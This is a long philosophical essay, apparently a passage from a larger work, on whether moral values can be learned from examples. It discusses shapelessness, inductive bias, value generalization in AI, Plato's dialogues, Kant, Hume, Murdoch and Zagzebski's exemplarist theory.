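The claim that rightness is shapeless is stronger than the claim that moral principles have exceptions. "Never break a promise" has exceptions, but one can try to write them in by adding "unless breaking it prevents serious harm and there is no other way to prevent it". Someone who thinks principles have exceptions may still hope to finish the list. If rightness is shapeless, however many qualifications we add in value-free words, they will not pick out the right acts by something those acts share.

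Most philosophers accept that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, a relation called *supervenience*. It follows that one could in principle list every possible situation with its verdict, as the table of 32 verdicts does for promises. Both sides generally agree that such a list is not a moral principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, therefore states the thesis in terms of *real similarity*: the things to which an evaluative word applies share no real similarity that one can describe without evaluative words. He adds that a pattern too complex for human language or thought would still be a pattern, so complexity alone does not make a value shapeless.

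McDowell's version of the idea is more cautious. He argues that however many cruel acts we list in neutral terms, there *may* be no way to group exactly those acts together without understanding cruelty. The judge's rule about promises may not be a counterexample, because it relies on the phrase "serious harm", which might cover a lost finger, a ruined wedding and a stolen diary. If only someone who understands why these things matter can see what they have in common, the rule doesn't identify a pattern in neutral terms.

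### The argument from learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith attacked shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000. They start from the way descriptive facts change our verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise, and we think it was wrong. Then we learn that this was necessary to save a life, and decide it was right. Later still we learn that many more people died as a result, and go back to our first opinion. Their argument against shapelessness is roughly this:

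1. People learn the word "right" from finitely many cases.
2. They can then apply it to new cases, and they largely agree with one another.
3. This would be impossible unless right acts had a descriptive pattern in common, which people pick up from the examples.
4. So right acts do have a descriptive pattern in common, and rightness is not shapeless.

The pattern can be extremely complex, and nobody needs to be able to state it. It need not be a single feature that all right acts share. Wittgenstein observed that games have nothing in common except a network of overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that "has this property, or that one, or that one" is still something games have in common. For instance, suppose a breach is right if at least three of the five features are present. Then 16 combinations of features make a breach right, and they clearly follow a pattern even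 though no single feature is present in all of them.

Some experiments suggest that people's moral judgements are too incoherent to support the second premise. Tsu instead accepts that people are competent with moral words and concentrates on the third premise, for which he sees no compelling argument.

He first considers Jay Garfield's objection that if people with limited minds can learn the pattern, it should be fairly short and clear, yet nobody has stated it, even for "game". The objection seems weak, since native speakers can recognise an ungrammatical sentence at once without being able to state the rule it breaks.

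A better reply, which Dancy also makes, draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on *prototypes*. People recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one, which suggests that they learn what is typical of birds and not what all birds share. On this account, an unusual right act counts as right because it has enough of the features typical of right acts. But having enough of the typical features is itself a pattern, much like the rule about three features out of five. Prototypes may explain how people learn without finding a feature common to every case, but they don't show that people learn without a pattern.

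Tsu also appeals to John Horty's work on *defaults*, generalisations that hold unless something defeats them. If we are told that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety flies, but we withdraw the conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. The changing verdicts on the broken promise fit this model well. But a learner must know what defeats each default. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend moral principles, argue that people could learn this only if a finite number of considerations mattered and a finite number of other factors affected those considerations in regular ways, which would also be a pattern.

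Tsu argues in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* that a potentially infinite number of features can matter. In his example, the colour of your shoelaces is normally irrelevant, but it matters if you promised your girlfriend to wear yellow ones on a date. Yellow shoelaces matter here because wearing them keeps a promise. A learner that understands promises can work this out without knowing anything special about shoelaces, so the example doesn't quite show that the cases lack a shared pattern.

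### A pattern in the judges

McDowell's work suggests that the pattern may lie in the people who use a value word rather than in the acts they apply it to. They share a sense of what is outrageous, what is funny and what counts as a rebuke, and this is why they apply the word to new cases in the same way. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognise this as filial piety, but a foreigner might watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common and still not know why anyone calls them pious.

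Jackson, Pettit and Smith find it incredible that people could apply one word so consistently to acts that share no underlying pattern. Tsu offers jade as a counterexample. Jadeite and nephrite differ in structure and chemistry, but people apply the word "jade" to both minerals and to nothing else. He adds that whether the two are similar depends on how one measures similarity, and that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have not said which measure they are using. By his own account, this undermines one argument against shapelessness but does not prove that values are shapeless.

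A learner does not need to know where the pattern lies. Human judges are finite, so some finite process produces their verdicts, and a learner that acquired a similar process would give similar verdicts, including mistaken ones. If McDowell is right, though, the learner needs something like the judges' outlook as well as their labels. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* gives some experimental support for this. In its experiments, AI agents repeatedly chose among actions described in text and received rewards based on people's value judgements. Agents that represented the actions in a more human-like way tended to learn those judgements better, both for morality in general and for ten aspects of value, including honesty and fairness.

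Some particularists think trained networks support their view, because a network can classify cases without using a list of rules. Jackson, Pettit and Smith defend a more traditional, rule-based picture of the mind, while Andy Clark accepts the networks but denies that they make moral rules unimportant. A network does show that one can sort cases without a principle anyone can state. But its fixed numerical weights are also a complete procedure, free of value words, for getting from a description to a verdict. If a network's verdicts matched those of competent judges on every new case, the network would be tracking a pattern too long for anyone to state, which by Väyrynen's standard is different from tracking no pattern. A defender of shapelessness could still say that the acts have nothing in common except the network's response to them.

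Väyrynen argues that if evaluative words are shapeless, so are many other words, in the sense that we cannot say what unites the things they apply to without using the word itself or closely related ones. For all we know, "pain" and "belief" are like this, since very different physical states might count as pain. He concludes that shapelessness does not have the special consequences for ethics that philosophers have drawn from it. This is encouraging for value learning, because people still learn "pain" and "belief" from examples.

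### No pattern, a long pattern, a short rule

For a learner, the important question is which of three situations it is in.

There may be *no pattern*, so that the table of 32 verdicts is arbitrary and the learner has to memorise every entry. This is manageable with five features, but 30 yes/no features give more than a billion kinds of case, and a judge giving one verdict a second would need about 34 years to get through them. Nobody learns ordinary moral words this way. To that extent the argument from learning succeeds, because people who have seen different examples and still agree about new cases are not relying on an arbitrary table.

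The cases may share a pattern that nobody can state briefly. A learner can still pick it up, given enough examples and a suitable inductive bias. Checking what it learned is harder, because people have no written standard to compare it with and must judge further cases or examine the system's internal workings.

The verdicts may instead follow *a brief rule*, though this is not necessarily the easiest situation. Suppose a learner that relies on similarity has 31 of the 32 verdicts and predicts the last one by a majority vote of the five cases that differ from it in just one feature. This works for every missing case under the judge's rule, because at least three of the five neighbours share its verdict. It always fails under the odd-number rule, because changing one feature reverses the verdict, so all five neighbours have the opposite one. A majority vote of all 31 known cases fails too,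 because 16 have the opposite verdict and only 15 have the same one. If coin tosses had decided the verdicts, the same learner would be right about half the time.

A short rule is easy to learn only if the learner's bias suits it. The odd-number rule would be easy for a learner with a different bias, one that considers only rules of the form "right if an odd number of *these* features is present", for some selection from the five. That learner needs five verdicts, one for each breach with a single feature, because such a breach is right exactly when its feature is in the selection.

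### Inferring values from other values

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, looks for regularity in the relations between a person's values. He calls the difficulty the *value generalization problem*: even a system that interpreted all our behaviour correctly would have to predict our attitudes to countless outcomes we have never had a chance to react to. Statistical methods work in some areas. Spotify can predict which unfamiliar bands a listener will like, because it has data on many other listeners. But this approach fails for outcomes with no precedent, such as new kinds of catastrophe, and a more powerful system can bring about more of them.

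People make such predictions easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from things the cousin almost certainly values, such as health. Similarly, if Miriam wants to avoid the flu and believes a vaccine would help, a system can infer that she values being vaccinated. It can also reason backwards from her getting the vaccine to her wish to avoid the flu. A bare utility function does not support these inferences because, like a bare preference, it leaves out her reasons.

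He suggests calculating the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + ... + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is the value the person places on o for its own sake, and x₁ to xₙ are the other outcomes she believes o affects. The impact on each is its expected value if o happens minus its expected value if o doesn't. Suppose Miriam rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes the vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected value is −4 with the vaccine and −10 without it, so the impact is 6. If she also dislikes injections enough to rate the vaccination itself at −1, its total value to her is 5. If she believed she was already immune, the impact would be zero.

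The method would help with some unfamiliar broken promises. Suppose someone promises to lend a neighbour a heater, then discovers that it leaks carbon monoxide and keeps it. A learner that knows the judge cares about the neighbour's life can predict that she will approve of breaking the promise, even if none of its examples involved a heater. Poisonous heaters and scorpions are alike in their effect on something people value, though not in appearance, and this is close to the kind of grouping McDowell had in mind.

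But the formula takes the basic values as given. If the judge cares about loyalty for its own sake, and not just for its effects, the learner still has to recognise which acts are disloyal, which again raises the question of whether those acts share a pattern. De Font-Reaulx rejects the claim that human values are irreducibly complex, but he doesn't say how many basic values there are or how a system would find them all. His best examples are easy ones, since almost everything people care about gives them a reason to avoid a catastrophe. Predictions will be less reliable where basic values conflict. He leaves open what a system should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone wants to smoke only because they think it is harmless.

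### How many dimensions?

A 2026 post on LessWrong, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, argues that values are learnable only if they depend on few dimensions. According to the post, evolution had to steer human motivation through a few simple channels, so that small genetic changes could alter behaviour. This compression would make people's values somewhat inconsistent but simple enough to infer.

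The estimates come from a formula that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004 for learning from demonstrations of expert behaviour. It applies when the reward is a weighted sum of k known features. A sufficient number of demonstrations is

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

where ε is the error the learner may make, δ is again the acceptable probability of exceeding it, and γ sets how far ahead the expert looks. The post uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With γ = 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps, 1,000 features require about 20 billion demonstrations. Ten features require about 120 million, which is lower by a factor of nearly 200.

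The post expresses confidence in the direction of its argument but not in its numbers, which have serious problems. It treats the formula's result as the number of demonstrations a learner needs, but the formula only gives a number that is enough. Most of the total comes from the long horizon, and a horizon of ten steps would make both figures 100 times smaller. Even the favourable figure of 120 million demonstrations is far more than anyone observes before forming a fair idea of a friend's values, so the formula is a poor guide to what learning requires in practice.

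Counting dimensions also leaves out how the features combine. The odd-number rule depends on only five features, half as many as in the post's favourable case, but no weighted sum of those features can reproduce it. The formula also assumes that the learner already knows what the features are. One of them might be "betrays a friend", which could be as hard for a learner to identify as rightness itself.

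The post cites research on language models as evidence that values have few dimensions. In that research, a handful of internal directions accounts for most of the effect of training on human preferences. A commenter objects that a model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The direction is useful only because the rest of the model already contains so much knowledge about elephants, and the same may be true of goodness. Another commenter adds that simple reward signals in the brain can produce complicated values, because people also learn from complicated experience.

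The post proposes a test. If values have about ten dimensions, a model's predictions of people's choices should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and more slowly after that. The prediction is loose, because the theory behind it implies only that the number of comparisons before the slowdown grows somewhere between k × log k and k², where k is the number of dimensions. For k = 10 these are about 23 and 100, so the figure of 150 includes a constant that the post does not derive, and a different constant would fit a slowdown at a different point.

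## Must an ideal be known before its examples can be recognised?

Even if right acts share a pattern, somebody has to pick out examples for a learner to study. If picking them out requires knowing what rightness is, a learner can get that knowledge from the examples, but it cannot have originated in them. Plato raised this difficulty in the fourth century BC, in dialogues in which his teacher Socrates questions people about the virtues.

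In the *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father over the death of a labourer. The labourer had killed a slave, and the father tied him up and left him in a ditch, where he died. When Socrates asks what piety is, Euthyphro answers that it is what he is doing now, prosecuting a wrongdoer even when the wrongdoer is a relative. Socrates rejects this answer because he asked for the form that makes all pious acts pious, not for one or two examples. He wants to use that form as a model, so that he can call an act pious if it is like the model and not pious if it isn't.

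Socrates has a practical reason for asking Euthyphro to define piety. Euthyphro's relatives think it impious for a son to prosecute his father, and a list of acts that everyone agrees are pious would not obviously settle the argument.

### Knowing examples without a definition

In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach accused Socrates of a fallacy (quoted in Wolfsdorf 2020, *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*). According to Geach, Socrates assumes that people can know that a word applies to something only if they can give a general criterion for it, and that examples can't help them find the word's meaning. Geach replied that people know "heaps of things" without being able to define the words they use to express that knowledge. People who agree on examples can look for a criterion that fits them, and people who agree on a criterion can use it to test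 examples. Discussion is futile only if they agree on neither, because then they don't know whether they mean the same thing by the word.

Anyone who teaches a value through judgements relies on Geach's reply. The person judging promises can say that it was right to miss a promised lunch to help an accident victim, even without a theory of promises.

Scholars disagree about whether Socrates made the mistake. In the *Laches* he accepts that soldiers who hold their position are brave, adds other kinds of brave people, and asks what they all have in common, which is the method Geach recommends. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith conclude that Socrates thought people needed a definition only to judge *in general*, and could know some clear cases without one.

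Wolfsdorf finds this too generous. In the *Hippias Major*, Socrates says he was praising parts of some speeches as beautiful when a critic, who is really Socrates himself, asked how he could know what was beautiful if he couldn't say what beauty is. Socrates had no answer and left angry with himself. Nothing in the text suggests the speeches were difficult cases. If he had believed he knew the clear cases without a definition, he would have had no reason to be angry.

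A different defence accepts that Socrates held the strict principle but denies that it makes examples useless. As *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* points out, the principle implies only that people cannot *know* an example is genuine until they have a general account. While looking for that account, they can still use examples they merely believe to be genuine. The convergence theorem for careless judges similarly doesn't require them to know which of their verdicts are right.

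Brickhouse and Smith's weaker principle would still limit Geach's method. If people can recognise clear cases without a definition but need one for disputed cases, the method works well for the lunch promise but badly for Euthyphro's lawsuit, where people don't agree on a label.

### Searching for what one does not know

Plato takes the point further in the *Meno* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2*, 1924). Meno has tried several times to define virtue, and Socrates has refuted every attempt while claiming not to know what virtue is. Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which people can search neither for what they know, because they already know it, nor for what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

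Socrates answers with a story he has heard from priests and poets. The soul is immortal and has already seen everything, so what people call learning is *recollection*. Since everything in nature is related, someone who recalls one thing can recover the rest.

To demonstrate this, Socrates questions a slave boy about a square with sides of two feet. Its area is four square feet, and the boy has to find the side of a square with twice the area. He suggests four feet, but that gives an area of 16. He then suggests three, which gives nine. Finally, Socrates draws the diagonal of the original square, and the boy agrees that a square built on the diagonal has an area of eight.

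The demonstration suggests a simpler solution than an immortal soul. The boy did not know which line was right, but he knew the area had to be eight, so he could reject 16 and nine. The puzzle works only if people know either everything about a thing or nothing, and the notes to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Meno* connect it with the question of whether knowing is all or nothing. Someone with a partial description can search if the description is good enough for them to recognise the answer.

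A learner in the promise example is in the same position as the boy. It can find the judge's rule without knowing it beforehand, because the judge can tell it whether each guess is correct. But the judge has no number to check her own verdicts against, so the puzzle now applies to her.

### Equal sticks

Plato, in *The Phaedo*, has Socrates argue that someone in her position must be using a standard that she had before she met any examples. The argument concerns sticks and stones of equal size, and it goes roughly as follows:

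1. Besides equal sticks and equal stones, there is such a thing as equality itself.
2. The same sticks can appear equal at one time and unequal at another, but equality itself never appears unequal. Equal sticks are therefore not the same thing as equality itself.
3. When we see equal sticks, we notice that they resemble equality itself but fall short of it.
4. Anyone who notices that one thing falls short of another must already have known the other.
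5. We therefore knew equality itself before we first noticed that equal things fall short of it. Since we have used our senses from birth, we must have known it before we were born.

Socrates adds that the same is true of beauty, goodness, justice and holiness. In the *Republic*, Plato gives a moral case like the one in step 2. Returning what one has borrowed is usually just, but returning weapons to a friend who has since gone mad is unjust. Acts of the same type can be just on one occasion and unjust on another, whereas justice itself cannot be unjust.

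Examples still matter in this account, because seeing equal things brings equality to mind. Socrates compares this to the way a portrait of Simmias, the man he is talking to, reminds people of Simmias. The comparison makes step 4 attractive, since someone who has never met Simmias can't tell whether the portrait makes his nose too long.

The meaning of "fall short" is less clear. Many readers take it to mean that no two sticks are *exactly* equal. Foord (2016), in *The Shortfall of Sticks and Stones*, argues instead that a likeness falls short of the original simply because it is only a likeness. A portrait of Simmias could match his shape and colour perfectly and still fall short of him, because it is cold and flat. This explains why Socrates says that anyone reminded of something by a likeness must consider whether the likeness falls short. A viewer who failed to notice the difference would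 mistake the portrait for Simmias himself.

If Foord is right, step 3 is easier to accept, because sticks are plainly not the same thing as equality. Step 4 is harder to accept, because although we need some idea of each to tell them apart, we might have formed our idea of equality from the sticks a moment earlier. The portrait example is misleading here because we already know that the viewer has met Simmias. Step 4 is more persuasive on the reading that Foord rejects, since measuring how far something falls short seems to require a standard.

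Modern writers have kept part of Plato's conclusion without the life before birth. Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, read recollection as an argument for innate knowledge. They note that the linguist Noam Chomsky called the question of how people learn so much from such poor data "Plato's Problem". Children say "growed", for instance, although no adult has said it to them, so they must be working out rules rather than copying. Parisi (2018), in *Complexity and intelligence*, summarises Plato's view as the claim that the brain already contains the rule and examples only select it, and he thinks this is correct for learning machines. A machine with M yes/no settings can represent at most 2^M rules. One with ten settings could therefore represent at most 1,024 of the 4.3 billion ways to sort the 32 kinds of broken promise, and no set of examples could teach it any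 of the others.

This amounts to saying that a learner needs an inductive bias, and it supports much less than Plato wanted. The learner that considered 243 conjunctions "contained" the judge's rule, but it also contained 242 others, and before the first verdict it had no reason to prefer hers. Similarly, a person may be born able to form the idea of perfect fairness without having singled it out from the other ideas she could form. Step 4 requires her to have singled it out, because otherwise she has no definite standard for an act to fall short of.

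### Kant on moral examples

Kant makes a similar argument in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), without appealing to an earlier life. He writes that one could not give morality worse advice than to derive it from examples, because one must first judge by moral principles whether an example deserves to be a model. He applies this even to Jesus, whom people must compare with their ideal of moral perfection before they can recognise him as holy. Kant holds that this ideal comes from reason, not experience.

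Kant has other reasons to distrust examples. He holds that moral laws apply to every rational being without exception, and observation cannot establish a law of that kind. He also thinks nobody can be certain that even one act was ever done purely from duty, because an act's moral worth depends on motives that nobody can see, and what looks like a noble motive may be self-love. Finally, he holds that people have duties that may never have been fulfilled. Reason requires everyone to be completely honest in friendship, for example, even if there has never been an honest friend.

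Kant does think examples are useful. They encourage people by proving that it is possible to do what the law commands, and they make a general rule vivid. Experience also sharpens the judgement people need to tell which cases a law applies to. Kant explains in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that further rules could not replace this judgement, because applying them would take judgement too. This regress resembles the one in Kripke's argument about "plus". A doctor can know many excellent medical rules and still go wrong with a patient, and the remedy is practice on cases.

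The *Critique* also says that an ideal can be useful even if nobody ever encounters an instance of it. Kant calls some concepts *ideas* and gives them a *regulative* role, meaning that they guide inquiry without describing any object in experience. He mentions the pure earth, water and air of the chemistry of his day. Nobody expected to find these substances pure, but chemists used the concepts to work out how much each contributed to what they observed. The Stoics' perfectly wise man is a moral counterpart. People can improve by comparing themselves with him, although they will never be as good as he is.

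Kant is surely right that we cannot tell from an example alone that it is a good one. If the promise judge holds up a particular act as a model, she must already have judged it to be good. But she need not have compared it with a perfect act, since she may only have thought it better than what most people would have done. Only the person who chooses the examples has to judge them, because a pupil can take them on trust. The pupil's teacher may have taken them on trust too, but somebody must have judged them first. Kant can explain how that person judged them, because he holds that every human being has the standard in her own reason. Anyone who disagrees has to explain how people could arrive at a standard without starting from one.

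### Correction before perfection

David Hume had already offered such an explanation for Plato's example, the idea of exact equality, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). People first judge by eye that two things are the same length. Sometimes they discover a mistake by laying one against the other or using a ruler. Later they get better instruments that expose errors in the ruler. After many such corrections, they imagine a perfect standard that would correct every remaining error.

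Hume thinks this standard is a fiction. When we call things equal, we are talking about how they appear after we have compared and measured them, and he calls the notion of a correction beyond all our instruments "useless as well as incomprehensible". He thinks the fiction is natural, because the mind tends to continue an activity after the reason for it has gone. For example, a musician whose ear becomes more sensitive every day will come to believe in a perfect octave without being able to say where he got the standard.

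People find particular errors by checking one judgement against another, and only afterwards think of something perfect. This reverses the order in the *Phaedo*, where knowledge of the ideal comes first. Someone judging promises, for example, might notice that she is harsher when she is tired and allow for it, then notice that she favours her friends and allow for that too. Eventually she might imagine a perfectly impartial judge.

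We still need to explain why each of these changes is a *correction* and not just a change. With lengths, we can do this well, because measurements from better instruments agree more closely and predict more reliably whether a rod will fit a slot. The judge has no comparable practical test for her verdicts, so she relies on a normative assumption when she decides that friendship distorts her judgement rather than improves it.

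Calling the fiction useless also seems too strong. People who believe a length has an exact value have a reason to build a better instrument, and the geometry of perfect lines has helped builders and astronomers for more than two thousand years.

### Limit-shapes

Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, took a position between Plato's and Hume's in *The Crisis of European Sciences* (1936). He traced geometry back to the work of craftsmen, who learn to make flatter surfaces and straighter edges. As their technique improves, they are no longer satisfied with work they once thought good, and they can imagine improving even the best surface again and again. This series of improvements points towards what Husserl calls *limit-shapes*, such as the perfectly flat surface, which nobody will ever make.

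Geometers then treat the limit-shapes as objects, define them exactly and reason about them, and anyone who follows the reasoning gets the same result. Measurement connects these results to actual wood and stone, which match the exact shapes only approximately. Husserl agrees with Hume that people arrive at the ideal through practice, but he thinks it is useful once they have it. He also warns that scientists tend to forget where the exact shapes came from and mistake them for the world.

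In the nineteenth century, the engineer Joseph Whitworth promoted a method for approaching flatness without a flat object to copy. A worker takes three rough metal plates, compares them in pairs, and removes the high spots until every plate fits the other two. Two plates would not be enough, because one might be a shallow dome and the other a matching bowl. With three, if plate A is a dome, both B and C must be bowls to fit it, and two bowls do not fit each other. The worker also has to turn the plates between comparisons, in case they share a matching twist. All the pairs fit in every position only if all three plates are flat. Throughout the work, even somebody who has never seen a flat surface can tell from the gaps that the plates are not all flat yet.

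Values would need their own test of fit. One candidate is agreement between a person's judgements and her principles, which is the idea behind reflective equilibrium. But it is far from obvious that only correct judgements could pass this test.

### Looking again

The British novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch described a kind of moral improvement that has no visible effects. In "The Idea of Perfection" (1964), she imagines a mother, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but vulgar, noisy and tiresomely childish. She hides this opinion and always behaves perfectly towards D. Murdoch suggests imagining that D has emigrated or died, to make clear that whatever happens next is only in M's mind.

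M tells herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. She gradually comes to see D as refreshingly simple, cheerful and youthful.

Murdoch was arguing against philosophers who located morality in choices and outward acts, and who thought that public rules fix the meaning of moral words. In her example, a mother-in-law, M, tries to see her daughter-in-law justly and lovingly. M has done something morally important even though her conduct hasn't changed, and Murdoch says that this task has no end. Learning from other people how to use a word like "courage" is only the beginning of understanding it. A person's idea of courage at forty is different from her idea at twenty, and it may be a deeper understanding of the same thing.

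If a person's understanding of an ideal deepens over time, some disagreements between her judgements are not random errors. A learner that averaged her verdicts from ages twenty and forty would lose part of what she had come to understand in between. Relying on her later verdicts would work better only if her understanding had deepened, since people can also become more timid or cynical with age.

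M's new view could be an illusion too. She may want to believe that her son chose well, and Murdoch accepts that some observers would explain the change that way. But M can name jealousy and snobbery as faults in her earlier view, which gives her a reason to think the new one is more just. Like the gaps between Whitworth's plates, these are faults that one can find without having seen a perfect example. Murdoch also speaks of an ideal limit, but the story of M contains only a series of improvements, which does not establish that such a limit exists.

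### Better without best

A person can notice a shortfall without already knowing the standard, contrary to step 4 of the argument in the *Phaedo*. Suppose the sticks in one pair differ in length by three millimetres and those in another by one. Anyone who lays them side by side can see that the second pair is more nearly equal, and that the first falls short of it, without being acquainted with perfect equality. The economist Amartya Sen makes the same point about politics in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain does not help anyone compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley, and the people who campaigned to abolish slavery did not need a description of a perfectly just society.

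Even a single example can seem to fall short. If a man breaks a promise without warning, we can imagine him breaking it with a day's notice, which would have been better. The imagined breach need not be perfect either. In another of her essays, Murdoch observes that people who study painting closely discover more and more degrees of excellence, and often conclude that very little is really good and nothing is perfect. As she describes it, they come to see that paintings fall short by seeing better ones.

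A follower of Plato could object that "more nearly equal" contains the word "equal", so the comparison depends on the standard after all. The objection is partly right. To compare pairs of sticks for equality of length, one must already know that differences in length count and differences in colour don't, and grue-like rules show that examples alone do not determine which differences count. But the knowledge that must come first is a way of ordering cases, and one can have that without knowing which case, if any, ranks highest. One can then use the ordering to define the ideal, by saying that a pair of sticks is perfectly equal if no pair could be more nearly equal.

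Such a definition may have nothing to apply to. The judge in the convergence theorem ranked broken promises by the harm they prevented and the hours of notice they gave, and both amounts could be any positive number. For every broken promise there is a better one that prevented slightly more harm and gave slightly more notice, so none is best. The theorem still applies, so a learner can converge on her whole ranking. A scale with an upper limit may also have no best member. For example, there is no largest number below 1, because 0.9 is smaller than 0.99, which is smaller than 0.999, and so on.

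Those numbers at least approach 1, which lies just outside the set, but some series of improvements have no limit. Suppose someone keeps revising an estimate upwards, by 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. The total eventually passes any number, even though each correction is smaller than the one before. It grows slowly, reaching about 7.5 after a thousand corrections and about 14.4 after a million. If she had halved the correction each time (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8), the total would have approached 2. Whether there is a limit depends on how the corrections continue for ever, so no finite number of them can settle it. The same is true of the corrections made by Hume's instrument makers and Murdoch's M.

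Where there is a limit, it depends on how we measure closeness. For example, we can draw a staircase of equal steps between opposite corners of a square with one-metre sides. With ten steps, the staircase is never more than about seven centimetres from the diagonal, and with a thousand steps, never more than about 0.7 millimetres. As the number of steps grows, the staircases approach the diagonal in distance but not in length, because every staircase is two metres long and the diagonal is about 1.41 metres.

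Sen gives a more everyday example of a misleading measure. Someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer in composition to red wine than white wine is. Similarly, an act that shares most of its features with the ideal act may be worse than one that shares few.

The same thing can happen with promises. Suppose an organiser breaks a promise, and the people she made it to lose 1,000 hours between them. Each loses 100 hours if there are ten of them, one hour if there are a thousand, and 3.6 seconds if there are a million. As the number of people grows, these breaches approach a breach that harms nobody if harm is measured by the largest loss to any one person, but not if it is measured by the total loss, which stays the same. Moral philosophers disagree about whether tiny losses to many people can add up to a serious wrong,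 so someone has to make a value judgement about which measure to use before anyone can say which ideal, if any, the examples approach.

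## Can pointing at examples fix what a value word refers to?

People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it consists of hydrogen and oxygen. They lacked the prior standard that Plato thought they needed for checking samples, and some of their beliefs about water were false. Yet they were talking about the same stuff that chemists study now. In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained this with a theory of *direct reference*. Roughly, "water" means whatever is the same liquid as *that*, where "that" picks out some samples. Something is water if it shares the samples' underlying nature, whether or not any speaker knows what that nature is.

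Putnam imagined a Twin Earth, exactly like Earth except that its lakes and taps contain XYZ, a different chemical that looks and tastes like water. Before anyone knew chemistry, an Earthling and her twin would have had the same beliefs about what they each called "water", but her word referred to H2O and her twin's to XYZ. The descriptions in their heads were the same, so the samples outside their heads must have made the difference.

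If "right" worked like "water", a few right acts could fix the whole value, including how it applies to cases nobody has thought of, without anyone first defining rightness. The deviant rules would also matter less. "Preventish" fits the judge's 20 verdicts, but it would still be the wrong account of rightness if it missed the nature of the acts she pointed to. This would not make the judge's standard easy to apply. Ancient traders referred to gold and were still fooled by lookalikes, because people can fix what a word refers to without knowing what that thing is.

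### Persons like that

Zagzebski (2010), in *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*, builds a moral theory on this model. As gold is stuff like that, she proposes, good persons are persons like *that*, and she mentions Confucius, Jesus and Francis of Assisi. People pick out these *exemplars* through the emotion of admiration. They can then investigate what makes exemplars good, through psychology and through detailed stories about their lives, much as chemists investigated water. Her other moral terms depend on exemplars:

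- a virtue is a trait we admire in an admirable person;
- a right act is the one that an admirable person would think the balance of reasons favours;
- a duty is an act that an admirable person would feel guilty for not doing;
- a good state of affairs is one that admirable persons aim at;
- a good life is one that admirable persons desire.

A handful of exemplars could in principle settle any number of cases. To judge whether someone was right to break a promise, we would ask what a person like Confucius would have thought. But Zagzebski accepts that an exemplar may have different reasons from the rest of us. Someone who often lets people down may have a good reason not to make promises, which a perfectly reliable person would not have. She compares her theory to a map of the world, which helps people understand the whole but isn't detailed enough to guide them across a town.

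The theory also depends on people admiring the right people. Zagzebski thinks admiration is generally trustworthy if it survives reflection and criticism from others, and that we have no better guarantee for our eyesight or memory. One bad exemplar need not matter, just as one mistaken sample of water need not. But she acknowledges that a whole community could be so wrong about whom to admire that even its concept of goodness was mistaken, whereas people cannot have been wrong about most of what they called water, since "water" just means stuff like that.

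According to Birondo's (2017) review, her later book, *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, again identifies exemplars as people we admire "upon reflection". One of these exemplars was Jean Vanier, who founded L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together. Thoughtful people had admired him for decades. In 2020, the year after he died, an inquiry commissioned by L'Arche concluded that he had engaged in manipulative sexual relationships with at least six women. *Moral Exemplarity* (2024), an article whose subjects include Vanier, attributes problems with her theory to its account of reference.

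A defender could say that Vanier was never a real exemplar, just as fool's gold was never gold. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a chemist can show that fool's gold differs from the other samples without making any value judgement. People stopped treating Vanier as an exemplar because they judged that what he had done was incompatible with being one. Learning that he was left-handed would not have changed their minds, though that might also have set him apart from the other exemplars. Their judgement relied on a moral standard, which pointing at examples was supposed to make unnecessary.

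### One sample, many kinds

The water in a glass is also a drink, a liquid and something transparent, so pointing at it does not show which of these kinds "water" stands for. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as", because one has to point at the sample *as* a liquid. Speakers avoid it by saying or assuming "the same *liquid* as that", so a description helps fix what the word refers to. Zagzebski herself says that observation can reveal a thing's deep properties, but that deciding which properties count as deep is not an empirical matter.

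Pointing at Francis of Assisi could pick out Italians or friars as well as good people. "Persons like that" presumably means persons like him in the respects for which we admire him, so admiration narrows the reference considerably, as "liquid" does when we point at water. But people may admire both his kindness to lepers and his indifference to comfort, and only one of these may belong to goodness. Exemplars may also differ in nature. Zagzebski cites research suggesting that there are three types, the just, the brave and the caring. If these types have nothing deeper in common, "good person" may refer to several different things, as "jade" refers to two different minerals.

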